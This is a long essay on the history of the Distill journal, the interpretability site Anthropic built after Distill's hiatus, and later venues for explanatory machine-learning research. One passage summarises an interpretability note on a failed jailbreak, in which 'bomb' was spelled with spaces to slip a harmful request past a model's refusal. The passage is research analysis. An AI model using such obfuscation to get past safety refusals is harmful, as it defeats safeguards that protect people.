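The editors also had to deal with suspicion about their own articles. Some people had seen Distill as Google's journal from the start. Two days after the launch, Russell (2017) reported it that way in *Google Launches New Machine Learning Journal*, for the supercomputing trade publication HPCwire. In June 2018, Kent Anderson argued at length in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that Distill "appears to be" a house journal, one that a company runs to publish its own staff.

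Anderson counted 21 Google employees among the 26 authors and wrote that 12 of the 26 had been editors of the journal. He asked how a prize committee could work with that many editors among the authors. In the comments he said he had less of a problem with journals that admit to being house journals, such as IBM's. He suspected that Google avoided claiming Distill because a company that publishes journals might take on a publisher's legal liabilities, but he had no direct evidence for this.

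Anderson's count of editors has the same flaw as his count of Google staff, because he again counted bylines instead of people. The ten oldest articles on Distill's front page, which match the ten he described, have 28 bylines, two more than he found, but only 15 different authors. Olah appears on six articles, Carter on five and Satyanarayan on one, so Anderson's 12 editors are three people, a fifth of the authors. By Anderson's account, Satyanarayan became an editor two months after his Distill article came out.

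A different count would have supported Anderson's argument better. Editors wrote or co-wrote seven of the ten articles, so a Distill article picked at random in early 2018 would probably have had an editor's name on it. That is a good reason to ask who had decided to publish it.

The proportion co-written by Olah or Carter then fell from 70% to 30%, or six of the 20 later entries on Distill's front page, leaving out editorials and counting each thread once. Counting the articles in the Circuits thread separately would raise the later figure, since Olah co-wrote all of them. The link with Google also weakened, as Olah remained an editor after he left Google for OpenAI, another of the journal's original backers. In both periods, Distill was run by some of its main authors. The suspicion that it was a house journal was fair in 2018 but doesn't fit the later journal well.

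Anderson also noticed that Distill had published only one paper so far in 2018, and he thought the editors' failure to answer his emails might mean they had lost enthusiasm. Two months later, the editors published an update describing themselves as overloaded. He had spotted a real problem, though their own account suggests exhaustion more than loss of interest.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online education, defended the journal. He described The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, and dismissed Anderson's advice that Distill should add an editorial board and a management layer if it wanted people to take it seriously. Downes wrote that people already did, and that scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt. He was right that Distill had a good reputation, but Anderson was asking about independence, and a well-regarded journal can still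 have editors who are too close to its authors.

Distill's editors handed articles on which they had conflicts of interest to acting editors. At first they found them through the steering committee, and they thanked Ian Goodfellow in particular for his patience. By August 2018 conflicts were so common that the editors wanted a way to find acting editors without asking the committee each time. They expected the problem to shrink as the team grew.

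Three years later they still felt the suspicion and defended their articles more directly. They argued that few people were interested in this kind of writing, and that most of the editors had taken the role because they were. They said each of their articles took an immense amount of work and gave readers something new, and they suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing. Their only evidence was the journal's large readership and some informal praise, which shows that people liked the articles but not that an independent editor would have accepted them all.

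The editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value, because they feared criticism. They concluded that a journal was perhaps the wrong structure if it made useful work look corrupt. This is partly fair, but readers were suspicious because publication in a journal implies that someone other than the author has approved the work, and that assurance is most of what a journal offers. Self-publishing avoids the appearance of corruption by not offering that assurance.

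The editors also gave up Olah's earlier argument that collaborators from different organisations needed a neutral journal. They now thought a website made for a single article would be enough. David Ha and his collaborators had already made such sites with Distill's template, and readers did not see them as belonging to any one author or employer.

### Why they did not hand it over

Distill's tired editors considered recruiting replacements but decided against it because they thought much of the journal's value came from its odd, personal vision of scientific publishing, and they felt protective of its quirks. They preferred to preserve Distill as it was rather than let the quality of editing slip.

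Distill's editors had imagined a fast review process in which they worked closely with authors. By 2021 their reviews had become slower and more like those of an ordinary journal, and the editors weren't sure the reviews improved articles enough to justify the wait.

The editors also worried that a weakened Distill could do harm. Its existence might be keeping someone else from running a better journal. People often cited it as a model for the future of machine learning publishing, although its editors no longer believed in that model. Anyone who copied it would also underestimate the work, because readers couldn't see the many hours of editing. The editors thought they should at least be honest about how hard it had been.

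The worry about discouraging others was reasonable in 2021, but later events have not supported it. In 2025 Oderinwale still saw no successor to Distill, though any rivals it had discouraged had had nearly four years to appear. She thought this was because Distill's team had not made its methods easy enough for others to copy.

The editors did not discuss paying anyone to edit. A salaried editor would have had more time and might have avoided the exhaustion. But a salary would have solved only part of the problem, because the editor would still have had to mentor authors and then accept or reject their papers.

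### The move to Anthropic

Another possible explanation, which the editors did not mention, is that some of them had new jobs. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to plan a new project with "a handful" of colleagues. Olah left that month too and, according to the 80,000 Hours interview, went to help start a new AI lab. On 28 May 2021, five weeks before the hiatus, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million and listed circuits and multimodal neurons among its team's earlier research. The announcement did not name Olah, but Fortune (2026) describes him as a co-founder who leads the company's interpretability research.

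At least one reader immediately connected the hiatus with Anthropic's launch. When Anthropic appeared, the writer of the newsletter Dynamically Typed pointed out that it had hired many of the people behind his favourite recent research, and hoped they would keep publishing in Distill. When the hiatus followed, he wondered in the newsletter's *ML Research links* whether he had "jinxed" it. He then summarised the editors' own reasons and said he understood their decision. He had noticed that the two events were close together and did not claim to know more.

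Olah's part in starting a company may have contributed to the hiatus. It would have left him little time for unpaid editing, and he was unusually important to Distill. He was a founding editor, an author of 12 of the 30 entries on its front page, and one of the four people who drafted the hiatus announcement. The editors also wrote that stopping would free their energy for new projects, but they did not name any.

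The editors' complaints are older than Anthropic. They described the overload and the conflict between mentoring and judging in August 2018, more than two years before Olah left OpenAI. In 2021 they thanked people who had helped them struggle with the decision "over the last few years", which suggests their doubts began well before Anthropic was founded. The journal had also continued after Olah's earlier move from Google to OpenAI.

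The dates, the new jobs and the earlier complaints are all on record, but the claim that the founding of Anthropic caused the hiatus is an inference from the dates. The new company could easily explain why the editors stopped in July 2021 and not a year later, since they already doubted the journal and had just lost some of the spare time that kept it going, but it cannot explain why they were exhausted in 2018.

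## What did Anthropic's transformer-circuits site take over from Distill?

In December 2021, five months after Distill's editors stopped taking submissions, Anthropic opened a research website called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. On its front page, the company's interpretability team said they wanted to reverse engineer language models and that interactive articles suited this kind of research. "Previously we would have submitted to Distill," they wrote. With the journal on hiatus, they would follow the example of the machine learning researcher David Ha, who simply made websites for his projects.

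Chris Olah, who led the new project, had helped draft the July announcement of the hiatus, so it was not just something that happened to the team. The announcement argued that most papers would do better without a journal. The team probably would not have gone back if Distill had reopened.

Anthropic's team wanted readers to see a connection to Distill. They took the word "thread" from Distill's format, and the last entry in their list of articles is the original Circuits thread, dated March 2020 to April 2021, as though the new site continued it.

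### David Ha's one-off sites

Distill's editors and Anthropic both cite *World Models*, a 2018 article by Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber about a program that practises a game inside its own simulation of it. Ha and his collaborators published their articles on GitHub Pages, which turns a code repository into a public website.

Distill's editors had praised these sites as neutral ground. They expected most future articles to appear either on such sites or on a hypothetical shared server for web articles, which they called a "Distill Arxiv".

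Anthropic's interpretability team puts all its projects on one site, and the first paper there lists Anthropic as the only affiliation for its 25 authors. Like Ha, the team can publish without asking anyone, but it gave up the neutrality that Distill's editors had admired in his sites. The site's name does not mention the company, though its news feed describes the contents as "Anthropic's Interpretability Research".

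### The first paper

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to do for language models what the Distill thread had done for image classifiers. Most language models are transformers, networks that read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The Distill essays had relied on generated pictures to explain what each neuron did, while Elhage and colleagues used mostly algebra.

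"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies models with at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. Their layers contain only attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one token to another. The simplest model has no layers. One matrix, W_E, turns the current token into a list of numbers, and another, W_U, turns that list into a score for every possible next token. This model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

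Now add one layer of attention heads, and write H for what they do together. Each layer adds its result to what was already there, so the model becomes

W_U (1 + H) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H W_E.

The left side is a series of steps, and the right side is a sum of separate paths from input to output, which researchers can examine one at a time. The first path is the simple model again. In the second, each head uses an earlier token to adjust the scores, so if A appeared earlier and B is the current token, the model gives C a higher probability.

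With two layers, attention heads can build on each other. Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads", which look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. An induction head needs a head in the layer below to record which token came before each one.

In "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the team admitted that many of the mathematical observations were not new and that leaving out neurons was a major weakness. A normal transformer alternates attention layers with layers of neurons, which the team had found much harder to understand. The new project therefore began without neurons, which had been the subject of almost the entire Distill thread.

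### Papers, notes and rough talks

The oldest items on the site, dated 17 December 2021, are a set of exercises and a series of videos that the team called "very rough informal talks". The first paper followed on 22 December, together with a description of Garcon, the team's software for inspecting large models. A day later the team added PySvelte, a tool for making interactive diagrams from Python.

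Through March 2022, the team tagged each item on the front page as a paper, a note, videos or infrastructure, so readers could tell how seriously to take it. Since then readers have had to rely on the one-line descriptions. Some make an item's status clear, such as "an informal note", "some opinionated thoughts" and "a preliminary note", but others give a finding without indicating how settled it is. The distinction between papers and notes was never sharp, since Elhage and colleagues described their full paper as taking "very preliminary steps".

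In May 2023 the team started a format for which they claimed even less. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) opens by asking readers to treat its contents as a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Some of the notes were early reports on work the team expected to publish properly, and others were minor points that would probably never become papers. The request was still there, word for word, in June 2026.

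The first issue had eight short notes. In one, the team admitted they did not really know what a "feature" was, although their whole research programme depended on the idea. In another, they said they would concentrate on dictionary learning, a family of methods for separating a network's activity into individual features, but worried it might be only a "convenient lens" that showed some features and hid others. They published a full paper on this work five months later, so in this case the note gave readers an early look.

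The format also leaves room for incomplete results. In Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey examined a failed jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick the company's model Claude into answering a request it should refuse. The prompt spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters and asked how to make one. Their analysis suggested that the word "make" played no part in the refusal. When they changed it to "detect", which made the question harmless, Claude still refused. Their method could not explain this unexpected behaviour because tracing it led to parts of the computation that the method did not capture, and a journal reviewer would probably have asked for an explanation before publication.

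The updates also contain material that journals would not normally print as research. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 includes job openings, a guide for people who want to work in the field, and a short essay by Tom Henighan on caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought carried heat. The caloric theory was wrong, but it led Sadi Carnot to his account of how heat engines work. Henighan thought that the team's own central theory might also turn out to be wrong but useful.

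Some notes report small experiments that would need more work before anyone relied on them. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson looked for features in the average activity over a whole turn of a conversation, instead of token by token. When a chatbot got a number puzzle wrong, the token-by-token features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking that turn out of ten, with 74% success against 95% for the token-by-token features. Because the judge was a language model, these figures are weaker evidence than human ratings would be, though the note points to a longer paper.

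The team has called the updates monthly. In practice they published 19 in the 38 months from May 2023 to June 2026.

### From toy models to Claude

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's news feed, lists 54 items up to July 2026, excluding the link to the old Distill thread. Distill published about thirty articles in five years, but the totals aren't comparable because Anthropic's includes 19 updates as well as videos and software. The number of items Anthropic published each year rose from four in 2022 to 19 in 2025.

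In March 2022 the team followed the first paper with *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, which explored whether induction heads are the main way language models pick up patterns from the text they are given. That September, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, they returned to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and had been a problem for the Circuits thread. They reproduced the effect in tiny networks and found that a network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

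The next step was to undo the spreading. *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer. Other researchers later used the same tool to find InceptionV1's missing curve detectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) used it to extract features from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Olah wrote that an autoencoder with 13 million features had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but that Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. He guessed that there were at least a hundred times as many features still to find, and that most of them might be too rare ever to extract.

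In March 2025 the team published two long papers. *Circuit Tracing* described a way to follow the steps a model takes to answer a single prompt, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. That October they reported evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. In April 2026 they reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts, which affect what it writes, and in May they trained Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language.

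The newest item in the feed, dated 6 July 2026, is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The team reported that Claude can describe, control and reason with a small set of its representations, while much more processing happens automatically. The term "global workspace" comes from theories of human consciousness.

These are the team's own summaries, and the claims have become much bigger since the Distill years. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues could use seven approaches to test the narrow claim that ten neurons detect curves, but it is much harder to say what evidence would settle whether a model introspects. The models studied have also changed. The Distill essays were mostly about a public image classifier, whereas the best-known recent papers on the new site are about Anthropic's own products, whose internals outsiders cannot examine in the same way.

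### Point by point

| | Distill | Transformer Circuits Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on publication | The editors | Anthropic staff; the site names no one in particular |
| Who may submit | Anyone with a complete draft | The front page offers no way to submit |
| Named editors | A standing team, with acting editors for conflicts of interest | None for the site; colleagues on *Circuits Updates* notes since 2024 |
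| Outside reviewers | Experts chosen by an editor, for most articles | People whose comments the authors ask for |
| DOI | Yes | None in the citation that Elhage and colleagues provide |
| Licence | CC-BY 4.0, which allows reuse with credit | None stated in the June 2026 update |
| Template | Free and open source | None listed; the pages have a similar layout |
| Interactive diagrams | Yes | Yes |
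| Corrections | Readers open public GitHub issues | Authors add corrections to the page |
| Comments | GitHub issues and occasional commentary articles | Comments by other researchers under some papers |

Anthropic's transformer-circuits site looks a lot like Distill. Elhage and colleagues put the authors, affiliation and date at the top, as Distill did, and end with a statement of who did what and a ready-made citation that gives "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal. Others cite the site the same way. For example, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, cites *Circuit Tracing* with the Transformer Circuits Thread where the journal name would go.

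Anthropic's team gets much of what Distill's founders wanted from DOIs by filling in the journal field in its citations. But if an article moves, a citation that contains only its web address stops working, whereas a DOI can be updated to point to the new address.

The site's first paper carries a long correction note by Olah, with the old and corrected plots. After publication, the team found a bug in software they had written to measure how strongly attention heads build on one another. To save computing time, the program reordered a chain of matrix multiplications, which is valid for some measurements but not for the one they wanted. The bug affected one diagram, which understated how much the heads in the two-layer model cooperate.

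That is at least as careful as a correction in most journals, but on Distill's GitHub pages a reader's complaint is public whether or not anyone answers it. Elhage and colleagues thank several readers by name for reporting errors, though the page doesn't list any reports they rejected.

### Who edits the updates

Editor credits are the only journal feature the team has added over time. The May 2023 and April 2024 updates credit only authors, but by July 2024 each note also had a line such as "edited by Adam Jermyn".

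These editors are colleagues who edit one another's notes. In the July 2024 issue, Jermyn edited three notes by Olah, and Olah edited one that Jermyn had co-written. Joshua Batson edited a note of which he was also an author. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Harish Kamath edited a note co-written by Nicholas Turner, and the next month Turner edited one co-written by Kamath.

Distill's conflict-of-interest rules did not allow this. Anthropic's team has no such rule because its editors don't seem to have the same job. The updates don't describe what an editor does, but nothing suggests that an editor can reject a note. Most likely, a colleague checks the note and helps make it clear, which is close to the mentoring that Distill's editors enjoyed but had struggled to combine with judging submissions.

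An independent editor would have been hard to find. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team estimated that perhaps 50 people in the world worked full time on mechanistic interpretability, and 17 of them were on the team.

### The same people, mostly at one company

Both of Distill's founding editors ended up writing for the new site. Olah drafted the first paper and was still writing for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in July 2025, when he revisited the paper's argument using an idea of features that the team had lacked in 2021. Shan Carter did not coauthor the first paper, but he is listed second, after Olah, on a note about the team's priorities in the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, and he is one of 27 authors on *Circuit Tracing*.

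Most of the people behind the Distill thread did not move to Anthropic's site, at least at first. Of the thread's nine listed authors, only Olah is an author of the 2021 Anthropic paper. Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chelsea Voss appear in its acknowledgements. Only four of the 25 people on that first paper are also on *Circuit Tracing*. The site has continued as its contributors changed, as a journal would, but its continuity comes from their employer.

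The founders had hoped for wider participation, and wrote on the front page that they might add "even collaborations with other institutions". The sentence was still there in 2025. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, who had co-written Distill's article on t-SNE and given detailed comments on the first Anthropic paper, was an author of *Toy Models of Superposition*. But most of the later work has come from inside the company. When the team has posted links to work on other sites, as it did twice in 2025, the work was on Anthropic's alignment blog.

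Outsiders have mostly taken part in ways other than joint authorship. The team publishes some of their comments, and in several updates it has summarised research by other groups, though in April 2024 it said its summary was "far from comprehensive". It sometimes tests that research too. In June 2024 it tried two new kinds of sparse autoencoder that other researchers had proposed, and confirmed that both reproduced a network's activity more accurately than the standard kind. The team then scored 100 features without knowing which kind of autoencoder each came from, and found no clear difference in how readable they were.

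In 2026, Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the insides of language models, published posts on HeadVis, the team's interactive tool for studying attention heads. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, also covers natural language autoencoders, the team's method for turning Claude's internal state into words.

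## Did anyone else take Distill's place?

Anthropic mostly publishes its own research on its site, so other researchers still needed somewhere to publish. Distill's editors had expected most authors to self-publish, on one-off sites or a shared "Distill Arxiv", and had pointed the rest to the VISxAI workshop. They also thought stopping might leave room for someone to build something better.

### Publishing without a venue

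Distill's editors were mostly right that researchers would self-publish, at least in interpretability. But they had pictured independent, standalone sites, and a lot of the work went to company websites instead.

Goodfire's article on circuit tracing, Anthropic's method for following a model's steps, is a good example. The researchers tried the method on GPT-2 Small, a small and fairly old language model, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". To finish the sentence sensibly, the model has to pick a number above 11. Readers can explore the features behind the answer in an interactive graph, which the team made with Anthropic's open-source viewer and which isn't available on phones. The team could not fully explain why one feature that seemed to pick out larger numbers promoted them whatever the starting year, so that it could support 62 as the end of a war that began in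 90.

OpenAI has started a blog for its alignment research, much as Anthropic did. Google DeepMind's safety researchers write short posts on Medium for colleagues who don't have time to read the papers. They put their more informal interpretability findings on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. At least one of these researchers has argued that a separate company site would do more for the company's reputation than for readers. Olah made a similar argument in 2017 for publishing in a journal rather than on a company blog.

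The forums are open to people outside the companies. The founders of the Alignment Forum thought that two decades earlier they might have started a journal, but that an online forum could offer faster and fuller peer review. Comments do arrive faster than journal reviews, but nobody has a duty to check the work. LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, an index of posts on the subject, lists 26 comments on Neel Nanda's 2023 post about a network trained on the board game Othello, and four on a 2024 post about a method for identifying features. Comment counts are a poor measure of how carefully anyone checked a post, since it can get many shallow comments or a few expert ones. Posts are mostly text and still images, and some authors, including Nanda, link to a copy on their own site.

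One-off sites of the kind the editors imagined exist, and Distill's free template has outlasted the journal. *The Distill Template*, an adaptation of the journal's design, gives authors in any technical subject a layout with footnotes, citations, mathematics and interactive diagrams. Other people have borrowed the design without advertising it. In *A more open process*, ICLR's instructions for its conference blog, the sample bibliography file still has "distill-example" in its name. Data on the Brain & Mind's *Creating a Blog Post in Markdown*, written for another blogpost track, provides a template based on ICLR's.

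It is hard to tell how common one-off sites have become, because no one has to register them. The template handles the typography, but the author still has to work out what the diagrams should show and then build them, which is the main obstacle.

### The server that never appeared

Nobody built a "Distill Arxiv". arXiv offers HTML versions of papers, but an author cannot simply upload a working web page. Oderinwale saw the HTML versions as a good start and suggested that authors could add interactive diagrams with iframes, which display one web page inside another.

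Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), an online journal that complements the older Journal of Machine Learning Research, came closer to taking Distill's place. It opened for submissions on 24 March 2022, nearly nine months after Distill stopped accepting them. In the opening announcement, the editors wrote that they were considering interactive submissions in formats other than PDF. In their annual report for 2024, they were still testing the feature internally and hoped to launch it in 2025. They announced it on 25 November 2025 as "Beyond PDF", a format for HTML articles with interactive figures and videos. This was three years and eight months after TMLR opened, even though the journal already had editors, sponsors and a working review system.

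Anyone can submit to TMLR at almost any time of year. Reviewers and authors don't know each other's names, and TMLR posts its reviews publicly on OpenReview. Shakir Mohamed, a member of its advisory board, had also sat on Distill's steering committee.

TMLR's editors care more about whether a paper is technically correct than whether it seems important. This could suit interpretability, where a careful study of ten neurons may look trivial to a reviewer. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* lists new ways of analysing, visualising and understanding learning systems among its suitable subjects, along with attempts to reproduce published results. "Curve Detectors" could probably go there now with its diagrams intact. But TMLR's editors don't offer to help authors design those diagrams, and clear communication is not their main test, though it was for Distill's reviewers. The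 format is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether interpretability researchers will use it.

Distill's editors had also thought new forms of review might develop separately from publishers. That has been slow too. In July 2026, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) still called for a new form of review, in which researchers would review mechanistic interpretability work continuously and together.

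### Workshops and a conference blog

VISxAI, a workshop at the main academic conference on visualisation, IEEE VIS, is still open to authors, as Distill's editors said it would be. Its organisers ask for "explainables" and "explorables", web pages that use visualisation to show how an AI technique works. The *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* took place in Vienna on 2 November 2025, and the ninth is on the IEEE VIS programme for 2026. The workshop predates the hiatus, though, and meets for a day or less each year, so it was never likely to absorb everything Distill might have published. The Journal of Visualization and Interaction might also publish interactive articles, but it is for research on visualisation itself, so most interpretability papers would not belong there.

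The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, did something more like Distill. ICLR's *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions* proposed a track for posts that explain and discuss papers the conference had already published. Authors could not write about their own work or anything from their own institution or company. This rule dealt with the suspicion that had bothered Distill's editors, since no one at Google could use the track to promote a Google paper. It would also have excluded most of what Olah and his colleagues published in Distill, which was their own research.

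The rules have since become broader. ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 invited any researcher or practitioner to review past work, reinterpret an existing idea, or discuss a problem in the field such as reproducibility. Reviewers don't know who wrote a post, and they judge its clarity and teaching value as well as any new insights or experiments. Researchers whose posts are accepted can present a poster at the conference. The posts are web pages, so they can include interactive figures. The 2026 posts went online in April and include one by Zairah Mustahsan on why AI evaluations need error bars (ICLR, 2026).

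ICLR has run its blog post track every year since 2022. The track is probably the best solution so far to the problem of academic credit, because a university that ignores a new journal may still recognise a contribution to ICLR. Distill was a new journal and had to earn that recognition from nothing.

Interpretability researchers also have their own workshop. In an email to subscribers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), the organisers asked for papers by 8 May and promised decisions by 12 June, ahead of a July meeting in Seoul. The workshop takes work at any stage and is "non-archival", so authors can still publish the same paper elsewhere, which Distill's strict rule against dual submission would have prohibited. Five weeks from deadline to decision is fast, but it leaves little time to help authors improve their explanations.

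### A journal that pays its reviewers

In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for research on AI alignment. They hoped to take the first papers in April at the earliest. When they named their editors later that year, they were inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

The founders of the Alignment Journal think existing venues serve alignment researchers poorly. Traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the subject, while conference reviewers are rushed and conference papers tend to focus on short-term improvements in what AI can do. On forums, only the most popular posts reliably get close attention from experts. The Alignment Journal will publish articles designed for web browsers, each with a PDF and a DOI, and will be free for both authors and readers.

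The founders' most unusual plan is to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 per review. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the reviewer beats a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, returned in three weeks, would earn $600. One reviewer of each accepted paper would also write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The founders tried both ideas on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, for about $850 a paper. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts, although the founders had expected them to argue.

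The Alignment Journal's team considers an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable for paying reviewers. At that rate, reviewers for all of Distill's thirty or so articles would have cost around $90,000, less than the $125,000 that Distill's backers set aside for its prize. That money would not have covered mentoring, which was a heavier burden than reviewing. The Alignment Journal also has a software lead and a head of operations, so its editors should have fewer chores than Distill's volunteers did. So far it has announced funding only for its first year, from philanthropic donors.

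Distill's editors wrote in 2021 that reviewers put in far more effort when they felt that a paper mattered to the community. In keeping with that observation, the new journal will also list the manuscripts under review on its website, and researchers can volunteer to review any that interest them.

The Alignment Journal may not suit the successors of the Circuits thread. Its editors want work on interpretability, and one of them, Daniel Murfet, does research in that area, but they will reject without review any paper that reports findings from inside a model without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They want claims that would still matter if the model disappeared. "Curve Detectors", a long report on ten neurons in one image classifier, would probably have failed this test. The founders don't plan to publish replications at first. They also require a preprint on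 arXiv or a similar server, which could bring back the "proxy papers" that Distill's editors disliked, although they allow exceptions for kinds of paper that the servers won't take.

*Mirror*, another 2026 launch, is closer to the Circuits thread in subject but very different from Distill in method. According to a notice on The Living Library, a site that collects such announcements, the Machine Institute runs it as a fully automated journal in which language models do interpretability research on language models and write it up. Such a journal could easily add to the research debt that worried Distill's founders, unless the models are also good at explaining.

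### Whether Distill has a successor

Nobody appears to have revived Distill. Oderinwale wrote in a 2025 essay for the Topos Institute that the journal had no successor. The table lists the alternatives.

| Venue | Review before publication | Open to outsiders | Interactive diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sites such as Goodfire's | None by an independent venue | Mostly staff | Yes, at Goodfire |
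| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | None; comments afterwards | Yes | Rarely |
| One-off sites | Only what the authors arrange | Yes | Yes |
| arXiv | Basic screening | Yes | Not in its own HTML versions |
| VISxAI | Organisers choose | Yes | Yes |
| ICLR's blogpost track | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TMLR | Yes | Yes | Yes, since November 2025 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | Organisers choose | Yes | It takes ordinary papers |
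| Alignment Journal | Yes, by paid reviewers | By invitation at first | Web articles, but no promise of interactivity |

Oderinwale's claim was a little too strong even when she made it in April 2025. ICLR's track, which has all three features in the table, was about to publish its fourth set of posts. TMLR's new format came seven months later. But she was right in a narrower sense that matters more to authors, since none of these venues gives them an editor who will spend days improving the explanation and diagrams. Distill's editors had decided that no journal could sustain that work, and so far none has.

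The Distill editors' guess about leaving room for others is harder to judge. ICLR's track and TMLR both began within about a year of the hiatus, which fits the guess. But TMLR's founders wanted to serve all of machine learning and would probably have started it even if Distill had continued, and ICLR's track was more a new kind of conference event than a rival journal. The Alignment Journal came nearly five years later, and its founders justify it by pointing to faults in venues that still exist.

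The most practical of Oderinwale's proposed remedies is to make diagrams reusable, so that a researcher who uses t-SNE, for example, could embed Distill's sliders in a paper instead of building new ones. Goodfire's article gives this idea a little support, because the team used Anthropic's free viewer and didn't have to design an interactive graph from scratch. They still had to write their own code to work out what the graph should contain. Shared components help only when many people need to show the same sort of thing, and a circuit in one model may need a diagram that nobody else will want.

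She also suggested that volunteers could write and maintain explanations together, as they do on Wikipedia or nLab, a similar site for mathematics, physics and philosophy. She admitted that people often don't contribute when they can. On alphaXiv, which lets readers comment on arXiv papers, most papers have no comments.

She also wanted grants for explanatory work, and measures of impact beyond citations, such as how often people reuse a diagram or how much better readers understand a subject afterwards. She proposed a shared publisher to obtain DOIs for small projects, since registering them takes fees, stable hosting and regular upkeep. This would be fairly cheap but would do little about the shortage of people with the time and skill to write the articles. Grants might help if they paid for the kind of work that Distill's editors did for free. The Alignment Journal comes nearest to this,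 but its budget for outside experts covers reviewing papers but not help with explaining them.

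## How is the work checked when a lab publishes it itself?

A company that publishes research on its own website can still ask outside experts for criticism, but no editor can refuse the paper if the company ignores that criticism. Distill's editors considered this when they argued for self-publication, before Anthropic's site existed.

### The case for asking colleagues

In the hiatus essay, Distill's editors wrote that journal review, besides catching errors, saves readers time by filtering out weak papers, can push rival groups to answer each other's criticisms, and may be fairer to authors when they are anonymous. But the editors doubted that journals were an efficient way to get any of these benefits. They thought that for every paper on a subject like COVID, where a mistake could harm the public, there were thousands whose whole audience was the few researchers a journal would ask to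 review them.

They also thought that journals gave people the wrong incentives. Many authors already ask colleagues for comments before they submit a paper, and the editors found this informal review faster and more useful than journal review. An author who organises the review wants it finished and can chase people. In a journal, the author has the most at stake but depends on editors and overworked reviewers who have no particular reason to hurry. A colleague is also trying to help someone they know, while a journal's reviewer is deciding whether to accept a stranger's paper.

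But a friendly colleague may go easier on a paper than a stranger would, or share its mistaken assumptions, and readers don't see the colleague's comments. Distill's editors had no figures on how many errors each kind of review catches. They proposed focusing reviewers' effort on important or disputed papers, which they had tried once.

### Distill's experiment with a disputed paper

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Most researchers treated these as a kind of malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered photographs until a classifier mistook a dog for a cat, for example, and then labelled the altered dog "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these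 pictures could classify ordinary photographs. The MIT team concluded that the alterations contained real patterns that help to identify cats, even though people can't see them. They called these patterns non-robust features.

The preprint came out on 6 May 2019, and researchers argued about it on social media, on mailing lists and in reading groups. Ferenc Huszár, who blogs about machine learning papers, had suggested that Distill try a "discussion article", and the editors chose this paper. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert looked for people who were already testing the results and approached other experts in the subject. Six researchers wrote six comments between them, including two by Gabriel Goh. The MIT team answered each one before Distill published the whole exchange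 on 6 August.

Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had both been sceptical of the main experiment, but each rebuilt it independently and got it to work. Nakkiran found that the result survived many changes to the set-up. These checks were useful because researchers in this area have to both design attacks and defend against them, and can easily fool themselves with a weak attack. None of the commentators reported a failed replication. The MIT team helped by releasing its code, models and data.

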